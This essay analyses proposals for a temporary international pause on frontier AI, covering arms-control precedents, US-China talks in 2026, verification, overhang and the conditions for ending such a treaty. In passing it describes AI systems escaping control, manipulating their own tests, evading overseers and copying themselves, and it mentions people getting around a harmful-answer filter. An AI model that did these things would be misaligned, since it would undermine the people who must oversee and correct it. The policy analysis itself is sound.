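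The test moratorium falls in between. It gave diplomats nearly three years to work out what they could and couldn't monitor, and the 1963 treaty used what they had learned. But they needed the fright of the Cuban missile crisis to reach an agreement, and the permanent ban covered much less than the moratorium had.

The rules that lasted after a pause let each side keep doing most of what it wanted, and others could tell whether it was obeying them. Inspections alone don't explain which agreements lasted. The naval treaty held for nearly 15 years without inspectors because battleships are hard to hide, while North Korea built a bomb despite having inspectors. The length of the pause doesn't matter much either, since the shortest one had the best result.

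The closest AI equivalent to Asilomar would be a pause in which developers agreed on tests that a model must pass before anyone trains a stronger one. This could work if the danger depended on a few questions that researchers could answer in months. If researchers needed decades to make superintelligence safe, the pause would end with no rule for continuing safely.

### How AI differs from the precedents

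AI is worth far more money than anything these agreements restricted. Governments saved money by scrapping battleships, and in 1974 no company was selling products made with recombinant DNA. A pause in AI would hold back some of the world's largest companies, much as naval limits in the 1930s would have held back industries that governments were counting on for growth.

Finke argues that AI combines the extreme danger of nuclear and biological weapons with the economic cost of environmental rules. Asking countries to limit something profitable can weaken compliance, as the Paris climate agreement shows. Its 194 parties had a February 2025 deadline to submit new plans for cutting emissions, but only 57 had submitted one by September. The United States has announced its withdrawal from the agreement twice.

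AI also advances faster than nuclear weapons did. The superpowers could spend nine years negotiating START because the weapons it covered changed slowly. In Gan's model, a follower that starts cheating two years into a pause catches up in 5.7 months, less time than the United States took to resume atmospheric testing after the Soviet Union did.

The most important difference between these agreements and an AI treaty may be how much a cheater could gain. After the Soviet tests of 1961, Seaborg told Kennedy that the Soviets had overtaken the United States in some areas of weapons technology. American officials were alarmed, but their country could still destroy the Soviet Union in a war, so it had time to recover. Twenty years of secret work on germ weapons did not give the Soviets a decisive advantage either. These agreements could survive a good deal of cheating, but an AI treaty might not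 survive one successful breakout if superintelligence would give its owner lasting control.

AI could in one respect be easier to limit by treaty than battleships, which threatened only their owners' enemies. A superintelligence that escaped control would also endanger the country that built it, so leaders who feared this would have a reason not to cheat. Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests likewise fell on the testing country's own people, and for more than sixty years the superpowers have kept their promise to stop those tests.

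## Whether governments could agree in time

A treaty can delay dangerous AI only if it takes effect before anyone builds such AI. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious accidents, but had not announced any limits on AI development.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to resume them. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials welcomed the decision partly because the talks could show Washington how advanced and how vulnerable Chinese AI was.

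On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. He kept American export controls on AI chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first AI dialogue was part of that month's trade talks.

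Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Early on 24 September Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). But Xi urged safeguards at the summit that day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Both governments later announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one calls it the AI Dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the American title doesn't mean the talks are about machines smarter than people.

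*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent did say in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

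The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). This was a shift from eight weeks earlier, when he had wanted no change, but he also said on the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

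The talks could easily stall. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on AI chip sales to China, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new restrictions as a test of the whole relationship. Because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs might interrupt it too.

China's own proposals are more favourable to international rules, but they don't include a pause. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026)). In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would coordinate rules and help poorer countries get access to the technology. Xi's words are encouraging, since a government that wanted a treaty would probably begin by saying such things. But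 he gave up nothing by saying them, and a country that is behind in AI has good reason to recommend caution to the country that is ahead.

### A week at the United Nations

World leaders gathered in New York in the same week as the Washington summit. *Statement*, by Aguirre (2026), who runs the Future of Life Institute, lists what they and others said about AI. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

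The UN cannot impose a pause on the United States or China, the countries that matter most, because each can veto a Security Council resolution. The 22 countries cannot stop American or Chinese companies from training models either. But Aguirre points out that any government can, without waiting for Washington, shut a company out of its market if the company fails to meet basic safety requirements. This would put pressure on companies that need foreign customers, but it would do less about a model that a company kept for its own research.

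### The White House Accord and the Sanders bill

On 29 September, companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

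SpaceX is taking part in the Accord, although its AI division was missing from the July staff statement. Outside auditors would also be useful under a treaty, because no one can limit what a company trains without knowing what it is training. But companies can later abandon these voluntary commitments, which cover how they manage risk and set no agreed limit on how capable their models may become. The commitments also don't bind any Chinese company. A treaty would make the US and Chinese governments answerable to each other for what their companies did. The Accord gives Beijing no right to see an auditor's report, and so no reason to slow down.

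Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding law instead. His bill of 23 September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses of Congress. If the bill became law, it could remove the suspicion that the United States was asking others to stop while it carried on, but it would not bind other countries.

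### Can rivals agree without trust?

Before the September summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that the United States and China each saw the other as the problem. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks they could still reach a limited agreement, because neither government would benefit from AI that copied itself without permission, evaded its overseers or helped someone make a biological weapon. Wagman would therefore limit negotiations to catastrophic risks and leave out surveillance, censorship and military use, on which the two countries will not agree soon.

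Under Wagman's pact, the two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. Developers would have to slow or pause particular kinds of work only if the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice.

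That is the same test as in Gan's model, and it is hard to meet. Foreign inspectors might notice an unusual increase in chip use, another of Wagman's signs. But they could learn that a model had tried to manipulate its tests only if its developer told them or let them inside.

The Financial Action Task Force sets international standards against money laundering without a treaty. Its members inspect each other's laws and publicly list countries that fall short, which makes banks wary of those countries. This shows that governments can enforce common rules without much trust, but the method is weaker against powerful countries. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it.

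Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, is more doubtful. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes a fatalistic industry in which people assume that someone will eventually build whatever can be built. Anyone who accepts this will find an indefinite pause impractical and can hope only to slow development enough for safeguards to catch up. Martin also stresses the money involved. AI stocks fell after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown in September, and one projection puts spending on AI infrastructure at up to 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a president who agreed to a pause would risk a recession.

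Martin's argument counts more against a long halt than a short one, since a treaty of a year or two would only slow AI development. Wagman's pact requires little of either government until a warning sign appears. They therefore disagree less than it seems, although Wagman has not shown that either government would stop once a sign appeared.

### Signing now and stopping later

The Existential Risk Observatory proposed a treaty along these lines in TIME in late 2024. The United States, China and any other signatories would promise to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The government institutes that test AI models would decide when that point had been reached. Until then, companies could carry on as before. After that, they could still build specialised AI, and general AI too if they convinced a regulator that the risk of losing control was very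 low.

This approach puts the slowest work first. Diplomats could argue over definitions and inspectors could practise before any government had to give anything up, and the halt could then begin without another summit. A government that doubted the danger could also sign, because it would expect never to have to stop.

The institutes belong to the governments the promise would bind. Although they are independent of the companies, as the proposal says, an American institute might hesitate to declare an emergency while an American company was winning. The temptation to break the promise would also be greatest when the sign appeared, because the leader would then be closest to a decisive advantage. And countries would have to register their chips when they signed, so that nobody could hide them during the wait, which makes the promise more burdensome than it first appears.

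Choosing the warning sign is harder still. The proposal suggests allowing general AI whose risk of escaping control is below 0.002% a year, the standard it gives for nuclear reactors. The AI Futures Project's example would let each company run a 1% risk of existential catastrophe every month, or about 11% a year, more than 5,000 times as high. No one can measure a risk of 0.002% in a technology that has never failed in this way, so a strict regulator would stop frontier development immediately and a lenient one might never stop it. In 2024 the Observatory thought all existing AI was far below the danger level. Two years later Martin wrote that OpenAI had "effectively lost control of its technology" during the attack on Hugging Face. Under a loosely worded treaty, governments might now be arguing over whether the halt should already have begun.

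### A cap on new data centres

A simpler treaty would limit how much electricity new data centres could use. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from before the September summit, proposes that the United States and China agree on a limit in gigawatts for each country and let countries that are further behind build more. The post models the inspections on those for nuclear material. Governments would declare their large data centres and account for chips and memory as they now account for uranium. Inspectors would make routine visits and could demand access at short notice.

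Negotiators could write such a cap quickly because they would not have to agree on what makes a model dangerous. The post also argues that companies would gain, since businesses are years behind in using existing AI and every developer is spending heavily to keep up with the others. Voters in both American parties dislike new data centres, so a cap might be popular.

A cap on computing power would work slowly, however. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Together, these rates would multiply the effective computing power for AI by 144 in two years. If a cap froze computing power completely for those two years, better algorithms would still multiply effective computing power by nine, an increase that would take about 11 months without the cap. The cap would therefore gain about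 13 months.

In practice, a cap would gain less time than an ideal one. Large sites take up to two years to build, so if negotiators exempted those already under construction, a two-year treaty might expire before it had much effect. Companies could also install more efficient chips in existing buildings, or move chips from serving customers to research. Registering chips would reveal the new installations but would not prevent them unless the treaty also limited computing power.

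The two countries would also have trouble agreeing on the number. Chinese chips generally need more electricity for the same calculation, so equal shares of power would favour the United States. China would probably ask for a larger share or for better chips, but Washington has so far kept export controls out of the AI talks.

### Starting at home

The US government doesn't need China's agreement to slow American companies. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could begin with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". As a stopgap, it could require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training stronger models. Regulators could then introduce the more flexible research limits that the group prefers, and add caps on risk once outside assessors were ready.

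If the United States limited its own AI companies first, China would also slow somewhat, since Chinese companies learn partly from American ones. The United States could tighten its limits if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China sped up. Auditors who had spent a year inside American companies could show Chinese officials how inspections might work.

People could weaken the stopgap by finding more efficient ways to run models, and companies might generate training data before the rule began and save it for later. The larger problem is that the United States would be giving up its lead, which may be only six months to a year, before it knew whether China would follow. Chinese leaders might prefer to let the United States continue its limits alone. Domestic limits are still the fastest option in theory, but they depend on a president who has said he will not allow strong regulation.

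### Building an agreement in stages

Current diplomacy most resembles a staged agreement, in which governments start with something easy and add to it. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, argued when discussing trade in general that early results on simple matters such as farm goods can build trust for harder ones such as AI (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the September summit's new working groups as an effort to make the US-China relationship more durable (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

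The two governments could start with the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods. Next, they could define a serious incident, register their chips, and each let the other inspect one data centre as a trial. They would negotiate limits only after that. MIRI recommends a similar order as preparation for the long halt it proposes.

Each stage would give officials practice, and a failure at one stage would not undo the earlier ones. But none of the early stages slows AI, and governments may be content to stop there. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not sign their first limits on long-range missiles until 1972. The former American officials like the talks on testing methods because they would reveal China's strengths and weaknesses, and Beijing may hold back for that reason.

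### How much time is left

Past negotiations took between three months and nine years. Whether that is quick enough depends on when dangerous AI arrives, and forecasts differ widely. In September 2026, *AI breakout time* estimated that AI was one or two years from improving itself without people. In Plan A's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if nobody intervenes. The combined forecast from the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but the researchers answered before AI had begun to do much of its developers' work.

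The table shows the chance that restrictions would start before dangerous AI exists. It assumes, for simplicity, that the chance of someone building it is the same every month.

| Time until restrictions start | Even odds of dangerous AI by late 2028 | Even odds by late 2030 | Even odds by late 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, like the 1922 naval treaty | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| 1 year | 71% | 84% | 97% |
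| 3 years | 35% | 59% | 90% |
| 9 years, like START | 4% | 21% | 73% |

Under the shortest forecast, a treaty that takes one year instead of three is twice as likely to be in time. Under the longest forecast, the extra two years make little difference, so a government that expects dangerous AI in the 2040s can reasonably prefer a better treaty that takes longer. A late treaty might still prevent some harm, but it would have to control systems that already existed.

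After signing, a formal treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the US Senate, which took about seven weeks for the 1963 nuclear test ban and over eight months for New START. A president can avoid this by making a political commitment that isn't legally binding, as Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can drop it, as Trump did in 2018. That risk matters less for a short agreement, since a two-year pause that began in January 2027 would end in the month Trump is due to leave office.

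Building a verification system takes longer than signing a treaty. Plan A sets aside about a year for it, but a short pause could begin with less of the system in place. In Gan's analysis, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up when a pause starts, so inspectors who visited the known data centres in the first weeks would have some months to look for the others. Two equally advanced countries would not have that margin, so each would want more of the system in place before pausing.

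Two determined leaders could therefore start a crude pause within months, even without a finished inspection system. Neither the American nor the Chinese leader has publicly asked for a pause. Their next chance to discuss it is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Ng reports that they expect to meet again. Another serious accident could change their minds faster than any negotiation, as the Cuban missile crisis did for Kennedy and Khrushchev. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had years of draft treaties and technical studies to draw on, and American and Chinese officials have barely begun that work for AI.

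## How a temporary delay could lead to lasting protection

When a treaty ends, developers can start training stronger models again. The delay will have made people safer only if something still lowers the risk after that. Some possible protections would take longer to build than a short treaty would last, so governments would have to start on them early or keep part of the agreement in force.

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, doubted that there would be enough time. He wrote that security against theft could take years to build. Nobody could predict when the breakthroughs needed in alignment would come, he wrote, and even decades might not be enough. People have since set target dates for better security, but estimates for alignment are still little more than guesses.

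| Measure | Time needed | What remains when the treaty ends | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested alignment methods | Unknown, perhaps many years | The knowledge | A new kind of AI on which the methods fail |
| Protection of models against theft | Months for simple fixes, until 2028 or 2029 for the strongest | Buildings, secure chips and trained staff | Companies that relax the rules to work faster |
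| Chip registers and inspectors | Months for a basic system, years for reliable monitoring devices | Records and equipment, but no right to inspect | A gap in the records, or methods that need few chips |
| Safety standards in law | Often several years | The law, until someone repeals it | Vague wording, a weak regulator or a new government |
| Defences against AI-enabled attacks | Different for each kind of attack | Repaired software, vaccine factories and so on | Stronger AI that finds new ways to attack |

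### Alignment methods and secure data centres

An alignment method that works would still offer protection after a treaty ended, because nobody can repeal it. Gan shows how the time needed to develop one depends on the speed of research. Suppose regulators want to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 5% a month until AI surpasses the top human experts. In his scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all the work about 17 months. If research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take almost three years.

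These figures come from an assumed rate of learning, and Lifland, for one, expects a much longer wait.

Alignment methods can also go out of date. Researchers might spend a pause learning to control one type of model, and developers might then switch to another. In a version of Gan's model where researchers learn less from early work and some of what they learn stops applying, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months instead of about 17. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep using the types of model that researchers had studied.

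Protection against theft matters because a thief could remove a careful developer's safeguards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company might resist an attack by a thousand experts with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The company would keep its most valuable models on computers with no outside connection. It would also physically limit how fast data could leave, so that a thief who got past the other defences still couldn't copy a whole model.

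The standard's goal is for such security to be possible by 2028 or 2029, and for a company that has prepared to be able to switch it on within six months. But companies can't add these protections at short notice, so they have to plan the buildings and order the chips years ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that developers could make some improvements fairly quickly but would probably need years to secure their buildings and hardware suppliers. A two-year treaty starting in January 2027 would therefore end at about the time this security was due, and a one-year treaty would end before then.

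Developers could protect their existing models sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could already build data centres that run finished models and resist attacks by the most capable governments. Fixed software and very limited outside connections would make these data centres unsuitable for most customers, but they would suit a pause quite well because developers would have no new frontier models to train. Once training restarted, developers would need the same security in the buildings where they trained models. Thiergart and colleagues warn that their limits on data transfer might make it impossible to spread a training run across several sites.

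Good security would also help inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that if a model exists in only a few known buildings, inspectors can watch how people use it. If someone steals a copy, inspectors may never know where it is running. However, strict security slows researchers down, so a company might relax it after the treaty ends and the race resumes.

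### Inspectors, laws and defences

Governments could set up a basic inspection system quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff would take relatively little preparation. Monitoring devices attached to chips or built into them would take longer. A determined government could probably get around these devices until engineers had done much more research and testing.

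The equipment would remain after the treaty ended, but foreign inspectors would lose the right to use it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if governments track every new chip, they need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. If tracking stopped for even a year, some of that year's chips could disappear, and a later treaty would need another search. So it would make sense to let the limits on training expire while the register and inspections continued. A government that wanted to race again might still agree to this, because it would lose little and would learn what its rivals were doing.

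As training needs fewer chips, hidden sites get harder to find and a register becomes less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten add that, much later, a secret factory might also become small enough to hide. So a register can help governments enforce another pause in the next few years, but it can't guarantee they will always be able to.

Laws can remain in force after a treaty expires. In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten surveyed, David Manheim proposed pausing only until governments had created a regulator for frontier AI, much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. This would give a short treaty a clear task. But putting a law into practice can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the law still had no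 settled definition of which incidents companies had to report.

The same document examines a proposal for a US government centre to test AI models before their release. The centre couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. If the centre were short of staff, such a law would put little pressure on developers.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which go beyond testing to include risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Outside evaluators would also work inside each company with the same access as employees. A speed limit would be especially useful after a pause, because it would directly restrict how fast developers could catch up.

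The AI Futures Project prefers a legal limit on the risk each company poses, but admits that companies would press the assessors to call their AI safe and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute is cruder, but it would apply to every company equally.

Customs among researchers might last longer than laws. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, an Oxford researcher, points out that scientists don't clone people, mainly because most of them think it would be wrong. He would like AI researchers to feel the same about building models whose reasoning nobody can read. Many of today's models reason in ordinary language, which helps people notice when something is wrong. A pause would give researchers time to agree on a rule against unreadable reasoning while there was less competitive advantage in breaking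 it.

Some defences against AI-enabled attacks take longer to put in place than others. A programmer may fix a software fault in a day, but hospitals and power companies can take months to install the fix. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through computers whose owners had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Regulators approved the first Covid vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, but a country also needs factories to make enough doses.

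A pause would help defenders by keeping attackers on the same models for longer. Companies could use those models to find and fix their own weak points. The fixes would remain useful after the treaty ended, though they might do little against an uncontrolled superintelligence.

### Why the restart could be dangerous

Everyone knows in advance when a short treaty is due to end. Finke expects that developers who were confident the agreement would not be renewed would spend its final months preparing for its expiry, as British shipbuilders did in the 1930s and Soviet weapons scientists did before 1961. AI companies could design their next models and use existing ones to write the training data. Governments could forbid these preparations too, but Finke notes that this would make the agreement harder to enforce.

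More companies might also be competing by then. Ord worries that a long halt could leave many developers just below the capability limit. Suppose one company is six months ahead when the treaty begins, so it could use some of that time to be more careful. If others reach the limit during the treaty, the company will no longer have that extra time when the restrictions end.

Companies would also press governments to keep to the date, because each extra month would cost them and their investors money on data centres they couldn't fully use. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that if countries outside the agreement caught up, their progress would create another deadline and make it hard to lift the restrictions gradually. She expected the public debate about when to restart to have little to do with the state of safety research.

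### Does overhang cancel the benefit?

An overhang would let developers recover much of the time lost to a pause, and the sudden jump in capabilities would leave them little chance to correct faults in weaker models first. Some people think this cancels the benefit of pausing.

Overhang doesn't always raise the risk, though, even if researchers learn nothing during the pause. With a fixed stock of chips, a fruitless year-long pause at the start of Gan's scenario would slightly raise the risk of catastrophe from 75%. If compute doubles every six months, the same pause would lower the risk to about 70%, because developers would spend an extra year with fairly safe models but then less time with each of the dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 would raise the risk, because the models in use by then are already dangerous.

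Gan warns that this result assumes each step in capability is equally dangerous no matter how fast developers take it. In Gan's model, the sprint after a two-year pause is about 2.8 times as fast as normal development. To estimate roughly how much the assumption matters, suppose this speed makes everything developers do after the restart 2.8 times as dangerous.

| Who can still cause a catastrophe | No pause | Two-year pause, speed adds no danger | Two-year pause, sprint is 2.8 times as dangerous |
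|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, once the first country finishes | 80% | 7% | about 18% |
| The country that finishes second | 99% | 79% | about 99% |

The pause is still well worthwhile if the first country to finish makes everyone safe, because researchers have learned so much, but if the second country's programme continues, the sprint cancels almost all the benefit. Slower safety research would also make overhang more likely to outweigh what researchers had learned. So a treaty that ends suddenly needs both productive research and a way to deal with the second country.

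The overhang might also be smaller than Gan assumes. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a chip shortage would also slow the development of those methods. In the model used by *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In one scenario with slower compute growth, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Those dates look late, because the paper assumes that task length doubles every seven months and Anthropic now reports a doubling time of about four months. The model also assumes that software alone can't cause runaway progress. Its results are therefore better evidence for a treaty that limits the supply of chips than for one that bans training while factories keep making them.

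Ord adds that a long moratorium might discourage investors from building data centres that developers couldn't use. A two-year treaty with a fixed end would probably discourage them less, since data centres begun during the treaty could open just as it expired. Governments could extend the restrictions to the few companies that make chipmaking equipment.

They could also destroy some of the chips they already have. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their bomber fleets in a way the other side could check. Ord describes how they came up with the idea of sawing bombers in half and leaving the pieces where spy planes could see them. Two countries could destroy equal numbers of AI chips in a similar way. This would leave them less able to sprint, but hospitals and businesses would also lose the use of those chips.

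### Restarting at the old speed

A gentler way to prevent a sprint is to limit the share of compute that developers can use to make models stronger after the pause. Suppose a company would normally use half its compute for this, and its total compute quadruples every year. Gan calculates that the company could advance at its original speed with an eighth of its compute after a one-year pause, or about 3% after two years. Limiting the company to that share would cancel the effect of the extra chips and leave the rest of its compute for customers and safety research. The AI Futures Project's example of a 5% limit would cancel that effect after a pause of about 20 months.

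In Gan's safest version, a company spends a year entirely on safety research, then advances at the normal speed for 18 months while putting all its spare compute into safety. This lowers the risk from 75% to 2%, but customers get no service for two and a half years. Another version starts with seven and a half months of safety research, then the company gives 21% of its compute to capability, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. The risk is then 8%, and customers lose only about 4% of the value of AI services over five years.

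Both versions assume that safety research works as well as Gan supposes, and neither accounts for rivals or for training methods that someone discovers during the pause and saves for later. The larger difficulty is that somebody has to enforce the limit after training restarts. If only one country enforced it, the other could get ahead. The pause could end after two years, but part of the treaty would have to continue for at least another 18 months.

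### Deciding when the restrictions should end

Finke examined how eight international agreements end, counting the two on the ozone layer as one. They included the naval and nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None sets criteria for ending once it has achieved its aim. Their terms for ending mostly cover how long the agreement lasts and how an unhappy government can leave.

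This makes sense for a ban on germ weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. Most people who want an AI pause do expect it to end, so they need something that earlier negotiators did not, and Finke compares several possibilities. In his table, "preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI.

| What ends or loosens the restrictions | Reflects the real danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free to decide | Has worked before |
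|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

A fixed date is easy to agree on, but alignment research may not be finished by then, so governments can't know how dangerous the restart will be. If they choose a limit on risk instead, they know roughly how much danger they are accepting but not how long they will have to wait. In Gan's model, one such limit delays AI by 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

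Governments could ask a council of experts whether preparedness had improved enough. The council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. Finke thinks governments might reject its answer because they could weigh the dangers differently or be more or less cautious than the experts. They might more easily accept a list of specific problems for researchers to solve, with the council judging only whether the solutions worked. But the experts would first have to agree on the list, and today they disagree about whether the danger exists.

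A measured test can mislead even though it seems more objective, as one of Finke's examples shows. Developers built a system to block harmful answers and invited people to get around it. After 3,000 hours of testing, nobody had got answers to all ten forbidden questions. The developers then opened a similar challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have ended too soon. Companies would also have a strong reason to prepare their models for whatever test the treaty named.

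An absence of accidents is also weak evidence, because weaker models can behave well for years even if stronger ones would be unsafe. Someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could also cause an accident deliberately. A global AI project would let its members choose a careful pace together, but any country whose membership was essential could block the restart by staying out.

A right to withdraw protects a government from dangers that the treaty's negotiators did not foresee, but it also lets a government leave for its own reasons. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile defences had no end date, but either side could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States withdrew in 2002, arguing that it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states. The treaty did not require it to show that the original danger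 was gone, and it had not done so.

### Finke's recommendation

Finke suggests combining these approaches. Governments would restrict AI for five years and create an organisation at the start to work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the countries would have to approve them. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

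The idea comes from the 1985 agreement to protect the ozone layer. Governments did not yet know what to limit, so they promised to do research first, and two years later they agreed on binding limits. AI is developing too fast for that order, so Finke would start with the limits and use the research to decide when to relax them. Starting with limits would also let the organisation see how safety research fared under them before it wrote the conditions for relaxing them.

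If extending the treaty after five years requires every country's consent, a country that expects to win an AI race can reject every set of conditions and wait for the restrictions to expire. MIRI's draft avoids this weakness by keeping its ban in place until both the United States and China agree to change it, but a country might refuse to sign a treaty it could never end alone. As a compromise, the limits could loosen slowly if the countries couldn't agree, so that neither side could end them suddenly by refusing to negotiate.

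Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the treaty began to catch up, the members would have time to respond. The notice period would work only if governments honoured it, and a country could prepare in secret before giving notice. Four months may also be too short for a country that had kept its promise. The United States needed almost eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union did. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

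A two-year treaty could use the same plan, but the organisation would have much less time. It would probably need to start with a modest question, such as whether developers could safely go slightly beyond the current limit.

### A pause that never ends

In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Temporary bans sometimes become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear plants for what was meant to be three months. Those plants never reopened, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023.

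Barnett thought an AI pause might go the same way because nobody could prove that a new model was safe. If people fear that an AI is hiding its intentions, good behaviour won't reassure them. A growing overhang would make the restart look more dangerous each year and give governments another reason to put it off. Governments might then need increasingly harsh controls to maintain the pause, or the pause might collapse into the race they feared.

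Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that a pause would lead to a world police state. He thinks voters would stop supporting the pause once it affected their laptops, and that global treaties usually fail by being too weak. In 2023 he preferred short, carefully designed pauses, partly because he worried about a future without AI. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but the chance of human extinction or serious social decline within a century without AI at more than 50%.

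Ord is more worried about restarting too soon. He prefers the word "moratorium" because "pause" suggests development will resume automatically. Under a moratorium, people who want to build superintelligence would first have to make a compelling case to everyone else. He thinks a moratorium might become easier to keep as people got used to it.

One argument for Ord's view is that a government can end a pause that has lasted too long but can't reverse an extinction. That argument is weaker if the pause collapses, because the world could then face a sudden race with more chips than before. Deaths from diseases that AI could have cured would also be irreversible.

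A treaty between rivals seems more likely to end too early than to last too long, because any essential country can end it by leaving. Germany's nuclear policy needed the support of only one country, and the lasting ban on atmospheric tests required the superpowers to give up little. AI is worth far more to the countries that would have to give it up than those tests were to the superpowers. An endless pause is a greater danger with national laws, which can remain in force long after the reason for them has gone.

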